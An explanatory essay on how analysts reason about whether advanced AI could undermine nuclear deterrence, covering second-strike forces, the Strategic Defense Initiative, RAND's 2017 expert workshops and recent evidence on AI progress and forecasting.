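# How analysts reason about hypothetical AI and nuclear deterrence

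## Nuclear retaliation and claims about machines that do not yet exist

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The National Research Council's *Analytic Issues and Factors Affecting Deterrence and Assurance* (2014), part of a study for the US Air Force, defines classic deterrence as convincing an adversary not to act by threatening punishment only if it does. The threat does little to deter an attack that would destroy the means of retaliation. Nuclear states therefore try to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. As long as two rivals both have this capability, a first strike would be suicidal for either.

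Some analysts think advanced AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which target a rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make such an attack a real threat to deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a more specific scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025) summarise and doubt this scenario in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*.

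In March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed AI's effect on nuclear deterrence on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. If AI leaves countries able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, such leverage will stay roughly as limited as it is now, however rich AI makes its owner.

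### The forces that have to survive

A state can protect its weapons by hardening, moving or hiding them. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in hardened underground silos or ride on trucks that keep changing position. Submarines carry missiles under the sea for months at a time. Bombers can take off before incoming missiles land. A state with land, sea and air forces has a "triad", and an attacker has to defeat every part of it at once.

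*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates nuclear forces as of January 2026. The numbers have become less certain since then because the New START treaty, which had required the United States and Russia to declare their deployed strategic forces, expired that February.

| | Land | Sea | Air | Warheads deployed / in military stockpile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 400 ICBMs, all in silos | 14 submarines, up to 280 missiles | 65 bombers | 1,770 / 3,700 |
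| Russia | 324 ICBMs, in silos and on trucks | 13 submarines, up to 208 missiles | 60 bombers | 1,796 / 4,400 |
| China | about 475 ICBM launchers, 132 of them mobile | 6 submarines, up to 72 missiles | 20 bombers | perhaps 34 / 620 |
| United Kingdom | none | 4 submarines, 48 missiles in service | none | 120 / 225 |

Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent. It keeps at least one on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard, so on an ordinary day an attacker would have to find one submarine and hit the others in port. The twelve F-35As Britain plans to buy will not change this much, because their bombs would stay in American custody under NATO's sharing arrangement. Russia and China accept truck-borne nuclear missiles, but the United States has none. Winter-Levy argues that this is because the American public would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven around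 its cities.

China is an exception because it keeps most of its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles, where a surprise attack could in principle destroy them. That is changing. The US Defense Department assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and launched satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, which would let China fire before the silos are hit. China's arsenal has also grown faster than forecast. Glaser and Fetter (2016), two scholars of nuclear strategy, counted about 45 Chinese ICBMs able to reach American cities and cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 by 2030. China had passed that number by the start of 2026 with its mobile launchers alone.

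### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani groups the ways to defeat a second strike into three categories. An attacker can destroy the weapons before they launch, which strategists call a disarming strike or "splendid first strike". It can disable nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. Or it can shoot down the weapons the victim launches. AI might help with each, for instance by sorting sensor data, breaking into networks or telling warheads from decoys, but the defender has countermeasures for each.

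Destroying every missile is a demanding standard even against silos, which are easier targets than mobile missiles. Glaser and Fetter analysed an American nuclear attack on China's roughly 20 silo-based missiles of the time, assuming that US intelligence had found every silo. The chance that no missile survived was between 55 and 95 per cent, and the chance that no more than one survived was at least 90 per cent. An attacker might well consider that a success, but it leaves a real possibility of losing a city.

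Attacks on command and control may only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may order retaliation if the commander concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if contact with its leaders was lost, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

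The attacker's best hope is to combine the three routes, because their effects multiply. In an invented example, a victim has 1,000 warheads ready. A disarming strike destroys 90 per cent of them, disrupted communications keep half of the rest on the ground, and missile defence stops half of those launched, so 25 get through. However, warheads would not survive in such even proportions, because those on a submarine survive or are lost together, and by Winter-Levy's figure one submarine could carry as many as 200.

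### How much has to survive

The dominant academic school of thought holds that far fewer than 25 warheads would be enough to deter. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would see the loss of one city to one hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

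American planners had used a much higher figure. In the early 1960s the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This required 200 one-megaton warheads by the estimates of the time. Glaser and Fetter explain that the threshold largely reflected diminishing returns, since warheads beyond it added little damage. Planners had not derived it from how much Soviet leaders were willing to suffer. The estimates also left out fire. In later estimates that included fire, 40 such weapons could kill a fifth of the American population.

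The rival school favours damage limitation, which aims to reduce the retaliation a state would suffer without necessarily preventing all of it. Its adherents hold that losing two cities is enormously different from losing twenty, and successive American governments have planned on that basis. In the exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues (2017), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that damage is a matter of degree, so any capability that saves millions of lives has value. Brendan Green and Austin Long added that a crisis between nuclear states is a bargaining contest in taking risks, and that a state which might survive the war as a functioning society can push harder. The state can do this without being sure of success, as long as its rival believes it might gamble.

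Glaser and Fetter resolve much of the disagreement by separating two decisions. Deterrence concerns a leader who is deciding whether to start a conflict. Damage limitation concerns a leader already in a severe crisis or war, who thinks the missiles may be coming anyway and must choose between possibly suffering a full attack and certainly suffering a reduced one. An official American document of the 1960s confused the two when it stated that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its own dead from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. It is hard to think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million dead but refuse to do at the risk of 120 million. So even if Kroenig is right that the saved lives matter, it doesn't follow that deterrence is gone.

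The remaining dispute is about probabilities. The expected loss is the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the damage if it comes. A capability that cut the dead from 120 million to 40 million would lower the expected loss only if acquiring it less than tripled the chance of war. Glaser and Fetter think it would raise the chance, because a rival that fears for its weapons has a reason to use them early, and they judge the net effect harmful at such high levels of damage. Green and Long expect some deterrent benefit, since China would be warier of entering a crisis at all. The two sides disagree more about the size of these effects than about the logic, and Glaser and Fetter concede in their reply that the sizes are hard to estimate. The policy argument continues. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Franklin Miller, a former senior official, has called for the United States to threaten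 Russian and Chinese military forces separately and in combination. The essay's author would stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and an adversary's leadership.

How capable an AI system must be to undermine deterrence depends on this dispute. If a system let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would remain. That would change almost nothing by Bundy's standard, but by Kroenig's it would give the United States a large advantage. A claim that AI "undermines" deterrence may refer only to an advantage of this kind.

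### Stability, and capabilities that nobody has

The world can become more dangerous even while retaliation remains possible, so strategists also assess strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes this as essentially the absence of pressure to strike first, even during a crisis. War can still happen in a stable world, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

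The steps that protect a second strike can damage stability. Goldstein and Salib list what a nuclear state might do if it feared that a rival's AI was about to neutralise its arsenal. It might hand launch authority down the chain of command, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Both would make retaliation more certain, but they would also make accidental or rogue launches more likely. The state might take these steps even if the AI could not neutralise its arsenal, as long as it thought the AI might.

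No known AI system can reliably disarm a nuclear power, and experts dispute whether such a system is feasible. The silo calculation above uses missiles' known accuracy and explosive power. Analysts have no such inputs for an AI that finds every submarine, and no state can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, which makes the inputs even vaguer.

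### Five links in the claim

"AI will end nuclear deterrence" sounds like one prediction. It needs at least five things to be true:

1. The capability is possible: some AI could find, disable or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.
2. It arrives by some particular date.
3. Its owner fields it before rivals adapt.
4. Leaders trust it enough to act on it.
5. The military advantage becomes political control.

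Someone who gives each of the chain's five links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a person can consider the conclusion unlikely even if they think each step is likely.

Goldstein and Salib warn of two opposite mistakes in judging what is possible. One is underrating how much AI could change, which they think is more common, and the other is positing a godlike AI that can do anything. Timing also matters, because a capability due in fifty years calls for different policies from one due in five. A forecast can date either an AI model or the weapons it would help build, and the difference matters because a model that could design a better missile defence may arrive years before anyone has built the interceptors.

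In Winter-Levy's account, a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can take countermeasures, the steps that keep its forces hidden, protected or able to retaliate. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Rivals would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but they might not notice better software analyzing intelligence that the United States already collects, which makes a hidden window easier to imagine. Analysts on both sides of the debate may be tempted by what Green and Long call the "fallacy of the last move", the habit of ending the analysis at whichever countermeasure suits one's conclusion.

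Leaders' trust in an AI system is a separate problem from its performance. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody has used in a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early "hype periods", when people overestimate how well a technology works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. A leader might attack with a tool that fails during a hype period, or leave a working tool unused during a trust gap.

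Political control is the step that enthusiasts most often take for granted. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for some years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. It had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars. These precedents are only weak evidence, because none of them closely resembles the case of a state that has just disarmed its only serious rival. On the other hand, Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are credible only over vital interests, and that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with superior AI might therefore win a series of proxy wars without attacking its rivals' nuclear arsenals.

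Nine attempts to reason about such a capability address different parts of this chain. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of 1983 to 1993, depended on whether a proposed defence was possible and whether the Soviet Union could cheaply counter it. Workshops held in 2017 by RAND, an American research institute, address possibility and trust. Part-by-part audits of submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence address possibility and adaptation, while Edward Geist's argument from computer science addresses only possibility. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) is about what rivals would do before anyone fields the capability. Pimpale's cost argument is about whether a defender could afford to keep up. The hacking skills of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, are evidence about timing. RAND's scenarios of AGI explore who would end up with political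 power, and wargames with people and with language models address trust.

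## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". It spent roughly $30 billion in ten years and never deployed a defence. Throughout, engineers, physicists and officials argued about a capability that nobody had, much as analysts now argue about AI. Because the programme is over, analysts can compare those arguments with what happened.

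Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of wanting a missile defence to weaken their retaliation after an American first strike. Even a defence that let some missiles through might serve that purpose.

### A defence in layers

An intercontinental missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning. This boost phase lasts only a few minutes, but the missile is large, fragile and very bright, and it still carries all its warheads, typically about ten. Once it releases them and any decoys, the defender faces many small objects coasting through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Heavy warheads and light decoys follow the same paths in a vacuum and separate only when they reach the atmosphere, when the defender may have 40 seconds left to shoot. Computing specialists advising the programme set out this problem in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The basic plan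 called for at least one layer of sensors and weapons for each phase of flight.

Weapons for the boost phase had to be in orbit, where most of them would be out of range of the launch sites at any given moment. The Eastport group assumed a weapon range of 2,000 kilometres, so each satellite could cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one spot, only about 2.5 per cent of the satellites could fire at them during boost. If the launches came from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, the share would be about 10 per cent.

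Early research concentrated on lasers, particle beams, missiles and electromagnetic "rail guns", according to a 1985 survey of the debate republished by the Nautilus Institute (2012). The most exotic candidate was the X-ray laser, championed by the physicist Edward Teller. A nuclear bomb exploding in space would drive beams of X-rays at distant missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Because a bomb packs so much energy into so little weight, rockets could carry the weapon up after a warning, and it would not have to be kept in orbit. Later in the decade the programme turned to Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that would destroy missiles by colliding with them.

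The system needed "battle management" software to coordinate its sensors and weapons. The software would have to recognise an attack, calculate trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon and check whether the shot had worked. People could not do this in the time available, so computers would have to. Artificial intelligence was one of the techniques under consideration.

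### Software that nobody could test

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent eight years on software for military aircraft, belonged to the panel that became the Eastport group. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In most physical systems, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the range between them. Software has an enormous number of separate states and lacks this continuity, so a program that tracks 1,000 objects perfectly might fail at 1,001.

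Programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody could do this for SDI, because the software's first realistic trial would be a nuclear war, which would end too quickly for anyone to fix anything. The software would face warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy had kept secret, and it would run on whatever part of the network the enemy had not destroyed. Parnas concluded that Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

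Parnas did not expect better tools to change this. The AI programs of the time often copied rules of thumb from human experts, and no human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proofs of correctness then covered programs of under 500 lines. In *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 draft now in the SAILDART archive, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. McCarthy was right about that, but Parnas also objected that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for recognising decoys they had never seen, and a more powerful prover would not supply the missing information.

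The rest of the panel replied in December. They agreed with Parnas on a good deal, calling battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and criticising contractors who had designed the weapons first and treated the software as an extra costing less than 5 per cent of the total. However, they pointed out that nobody can run a full-scale test of a nuclear attack either, and that Americans trust their missiles anyway. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's. The panel wanted to build the shield from groups of satellites that could likewise fight with little help from one another, so that tests of a small part would show how the whole was likely to perform. They estimated that tight coordination, for example to stop two weapons firing at the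 same target, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

This reply deals well with errors caused by interactions between the parts of a large system, but it is weaker against an enemy's surprises. If a new decoy fools one satellite, it will probably fool all the others running the same software, so their failures would not be independent. The panel also proposed simulating very many battles, but a simulation contains only the decoys its designers have thought of. Using different weapons in different layers would help somewhat, as the mix of land, sea and air forces does for the offence.

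Parnas and the panel were also judging the shield against different goals. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether a president could stop worrying about nuclear missiles. The panel hoped that by 2000 to 2010 a defence could leave Soviet planners unable to count on a successful attack, which requires much less confidence on the American side. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz wrote in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that proposing national policy had not been their job, meaning that they had not said how good the shield had to be. Parnas's argument about trust holds up well against Reagan's original goal, but he showed only that nobody could know in advance that the shield would work, not that it would fail.

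### The physicists' measurements

The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, took a different approach. It convened a panel to compare what directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) could do with what missile defence would require. The panel included scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and the Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. In 1987 Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, reported that every candidate needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality. These are some of the gaps, with the ratios worked out from the panel's figures where it did not state them:

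| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen fluoride laser, powered by a chemical reaction | over 200 kilowatts | at least 20 megawatts | 100 times |
| Iodine laser, also chemical | 5 kilowatts | at least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser, ultraviolet pulses from an excited gas | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 100 megajoules per pulse | 10,000 times |
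| Free-electron laser, at a wavelength of one micrometre | 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Electron beam, guided along a channel made by a laser | 95 metres | over 1,000 kilometres | over 10,000 times |

Hydrogen fluoride lasers were closest to the required power, but they were not the most promising weapon because their long wavelength demanded very large mirrors and the atmosphere absorbed their light. Ground-based lasers of other kinds would need mirrors that corrected for turbulence with more than 10,000 tiny actuators. Experimenters had used fewer than 100, and at low power. Physicists had shown that a nuclear explosion could drive an X-ray laser, but nobody had shown that such a laser could be a useful weapon, and its beam would not work below an altitude of about 80 kilometres.

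The panel said that it lacked the information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that getting it would take "a decade or more of intensive research". Supporters of SDI thought this too gloomy. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory published a more optimistic 70-page paper within weeks, then argued the point with the panel's chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the panel had ignored rapid recent progress, for instance in particle beams.

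The supporters' point was reasonable in principle, because no one can tell from a 10,000-fold gap how long it will take to close. But the physicists' caution proved right, and SDI ended six years later without a laser or particle beam fit for use against missiles. In a 2010 test, an airborne iodine laser of about a megawatt destroyed a short-range missile. The technology had improved about 200-fold in 23 years but was still hundreds of times short of the panel's figure.

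### Nitze's conditions

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms-control adviser, said that even a shield that worked would be worth having only if it could survive an attack on itself and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences must cost less than adding the missiles to beat them. TIME reported him saying that if the technologies could not meet these standards, "we are not about to deploy them". A third condition, that the defence should be effective, attracted less argument.

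In May 1985, Reagan made the two conditions official policy in a White House directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*. According to the directive, a fragile shield would tempt an enemy to attack it first in a crisis, and a shield that cost more than the missiles needed to overwhelm it would encourage the enemy to build those missiles.

The Eastport group's calculations show how hard the cost condition was to meet. If the Soviet Union added missiles at a single site, the United States would have to orbit 40 more interceptors to have one more within reach during the boost phase. Even if the launches were spread over the larger area, it would need ten. But each hit could destroy ten warheads at once, so a cheap enough interceptor might still have met the condition.

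The first real plan did poorly on both conditions. In January 1987 William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council staff described it in a secret memorandum. The Pentagon wanted 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, starting as early as 1993, at a cost of $32 to $60 billion. Its half-page paper on how the satellites would survive counted 52 Soviet interceptors that could threaten them, but left out ballistic missiles reprogrammed to hit targets in orbit, reloads for the interceptors, and a large laser at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, proposed replacing the conditions with a requirement that each deployment be part of the eventual whole, which almost any first step would have met.

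Tobey and Steiner conceded that Weinberger had a "limited but legitimate point" about cost. The first satellites in any system carry large fixed costs, so comparing the cost of one interceptor with that of one warhead could rule out every plan. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defence, charged that the conditions "were put in to kill" SDI. William Burns, a general who had served under Nitze, answered that they were a way of killing an early and imprudent deployment. Both remarks appear in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

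Nitze's conditions were useful because they made officials consider what the enemy would do next. Officials could not settle the argument with these conditions alone, because nobody knew what either the shield or the countermeasures would cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as the shield, and disputes it. Pimpale's work on AI and deterrence also discusses such cost ratios.

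### What Moscow did

The Soviet Union had to decide how to respond long before anyone could know whether the shield would work. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. An official commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

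The Soviet defence industry asked for a matching programme anyway, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large groups of projects, one for ground-based defences and the other for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a multi-layered defence became necessary, with no commitment to deploy it. Most of the projects were older than SDI. Work on the Skif laser satellite, for instance, had begun in 1976. Podvig thinks SDI mainly made it easier for the industry to lobby for things it already wanted.

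The Soviet Union soon gave up on matching the United States and concentrated on cheaper responses, namely better missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Nitze had anticipated this reaction in his conditions. Some of these weapons projects continued after both SDI and the Soviet Union had ended.

Historians disagree about whether SDI helped to end the Cold War. Some argue that it pushed Soviet leaders into concessions by convincing them that their economy could not sustain another technological race. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also believes that it played some part, as he explains in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Other historians attribute the concessions to developments inside the Soviet Union. The negotiating record can support either view. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviets offered deep cuts in their missiles, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.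 A year later, they dropped their objections to SDI and signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Podvig agrees with the second school and argues that SDI made arms control harder. Kataev's papers are good evidence of what the ministries planned and built, but weaker evidence of what Mikhail Gorbachev privately feared. They do show that the Soviet Union spent heavily in response to a weapon that did not exist, despite sceptical advice from experts.

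### Brilliant Pebbles and the end of the programme

Brilliant Pebbles was developed at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the late 1980s and became the planned space layer of the missile defense in 1990. Each interceptor would orbit alone, with its own sensors and computer, and steer itself into a rising missile. This design avoided several of the earlier criticisms. It used no lasers, so the physicists' table of shortfalls did not apply, and their panel had not reviewed weapons that destroy by impact. An enemy would not be able to eliminate ten interceptors by destroying one satellite. The Pebbles could also act largely on their own, much as the Eastport group had recommended, so testing a few would give evidence about how the rest would perform.

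Most of the Pebbles would still be out of range at any moment, and the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned out faster. Three test flights between 1990 and 1992 were at best partial successes, and none came close to simulating a real attack.

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal to stopping a limited strike of up to about 200 warheads, with around 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles interceptors in orbit. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defense secretary, replaced the SDI office with one whose priority was defense against shorter-range missiles. Brilliant Pebbles lost its funding the same year. The United States gave up the shield because the Soviet threat had ended and the money was needed elsewhere. No experiment had shown whether the shield would have worked.

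## RAND's expert workshops of 2017

While physicists argued about lasers for SDI, another American project tried to use AI against Soviet missiles on the ground. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the late 1980s aimed to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans, so that B-2 bombers could hunt mobile missile launchers. The AI of the time was not good enough. By 2017 neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, had improved so much that the idea looked plausible again. Nobody could measure the AI of the future as the physicists had measured their lasers, so RAND brought together experts on AI and nuclear weapons and asked how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018), two RAND researchers, summarised the discussions in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*

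### The workshops

On 1 May 2017, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica. They started from the premise that world politics would be easier to predict than AI, so the organisers gave them four political scenarios and let them work out where AI might come in:

- The New START treaty collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead over the United States in strategic nuclear arms by the early 2030s.
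- China gradually builds its arsenal up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons against an invading Indian force, and India withdraws.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

Participants filled in each country's forces and sensors, then looked for uses of AI that might interest nuclear states. They assumed that future weapons would be much like those already in development, because militaries are slow to buy new weapons, but that AI could advance much faster. The political premise has held up fairly well so far, since New START has lapsed and China's arsenal is growing, although it is still far short of parity.

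The group seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a standoff less stable. It also assumed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart. That may be true, but if the counterpart arrives five years late, the standoff could remain less stable until then.

On 25 May, 19 people met in San Francisco. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They divided into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In this technique, one neural network learns to make convincing fakes by competing with another that learns to spot them. The group argued that most learning systems are inherently vulnerable to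 such deception, so a state could keep its launchers hidden by fooling the AI used to find them.

Researchers had already shown that an attacker can make a program give an image any label they choose, using changes too small for a person to notice, even without access to the program. Hiding a truck is harder than altering a digital image because the defender has to fool several kinds of sensor at once and can't easily check whether the trick has worked on a secret system. The specialist's point is a good reason to doubt that tracking would be reliable, but it doesn't show that a defender could count on staying hidden.

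The last workshop took place on 9 June in Arlington, Virginia. Its 15 participants included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, and RAND asked them how they would deal with the problems raised earlier. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications that a tracking system relies on rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus about fooling neural networks, possibly because most of them did not know the technique, so their answer on tracking may have depended a good deal on who attended.

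Geist and Lohn also drew on an unpublished RAND calculation about an obstacle that neither San Francisco group had based its argument on. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Covering one launcher with submarine-launched missiles ten minutes away would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby. Better image recognition would not shorten the flight, so the attacker would also have to move its forces up to the rival's borders, where the rival would probably notice them.

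### Four futures and three camps

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' views of AI into four possible futures. AI might become superintelligent, improve steadily, level off once current techniques matured, or make a sudden but limited jump, for instance if a program rewrote itself until it reached the limits of its hardware. They treated the limited jump and steady improvement as practically the same for nuclear purposes, because by 2040 either could produce AI that far exceeds people at many tasks but still makes mistakes.

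They also divided the experts into three camps. One camp, the Complacents, thought AI would change little because the data were too poor and the problems too hard. They expected that even in 2040 no AI would be able to tell real launchers from decoys. They also thought that judging whether to escalate a nuclear crisis was so broad a task that a machine better at it than people would have to be better than people in general. That argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because more people expect such machines soon. The argument from poor data holds up better, since it resembles Parnas's point about decoys that nobody has seen.

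Alarmists thought that AI would make existing nuclear forces vulnerable, or at least look vulnerable, and many wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. Some remembered from personal experience how inept earlier programs for similar purposes had been. Subversionists concentrated on what an enemy could do to the AI by hacking it, tampering with the data it learned from or feeding it misleading inputs. They could see AI as either stabilizing or destabilizing. A state has less reason to fear a first strike if it is sure it can fool a rival's tracking system, but it may be tempted to launch one if it is sure it can fool the rival's early-warning system.

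Geist and Lohn report no votes or probabilities. They suspect that the Complacents were underrepresented, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. The workshops are therefore useful as a collection of arguments, but the number of participants persuaded by an argument would be weak evidence of whether it is right.

### Setting superintelligence aside

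Geist and Lohn said little about the two extreme futures, which in their view had "only limited relevance for the future of nuclear warfare". They thought little would change if AI stalled. They left out superintelligence because of an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an AI able to improve itself might pass human intelligence within hours or minutes and then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, while a malevolent one would have many ways to kill everyone besides nuclear weapons.

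This leaves out the case that now worries many analysts, in which an obedient superintelligence serves a government that wants to disarm a rival. Aschenbrenner's scenario of sensors and tiny drones is one example. None of the three camps, in Geist and Lohn's summary, considered it. Perhaps nobody could control such a system, but that is an open question and a weak reason to exclude the most dangerous military case.

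Geist and Lohn also noted that most AI experts did not see superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence directly relevant to this view in 2026, after spending about 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

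If the doubled pace lasted, the progress that the old pace would have brought by 2040 would arrive around 2033. The doubling is a rough estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its assessments. This makes METR's judgement more credible but doesn't let outsiders check it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

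Even the high figure is far from Bostrom's explosion within hours. A gradual acceleration makes the gap in Geist and Lohn's analysis more serious, because governments could have several years with very capable AI that they still controlled. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Searching for submarines and mobile launchers is different, because the enemy hides them and the searcher often never learns whether it was right. An AI company can therefore double its pace on coding and mathematics without getting twice as close to a disarming strike.

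### How well experts forecast AI

The experts of 2017 had little evidence for judging how soon such AI might come. A survey of AI researchers from that year, cited in Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, asked when an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research. The average answer was about 45 years, with a range from about 15 to almost 85. It took nine years, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

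Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. These are some of the misses:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
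| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
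| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

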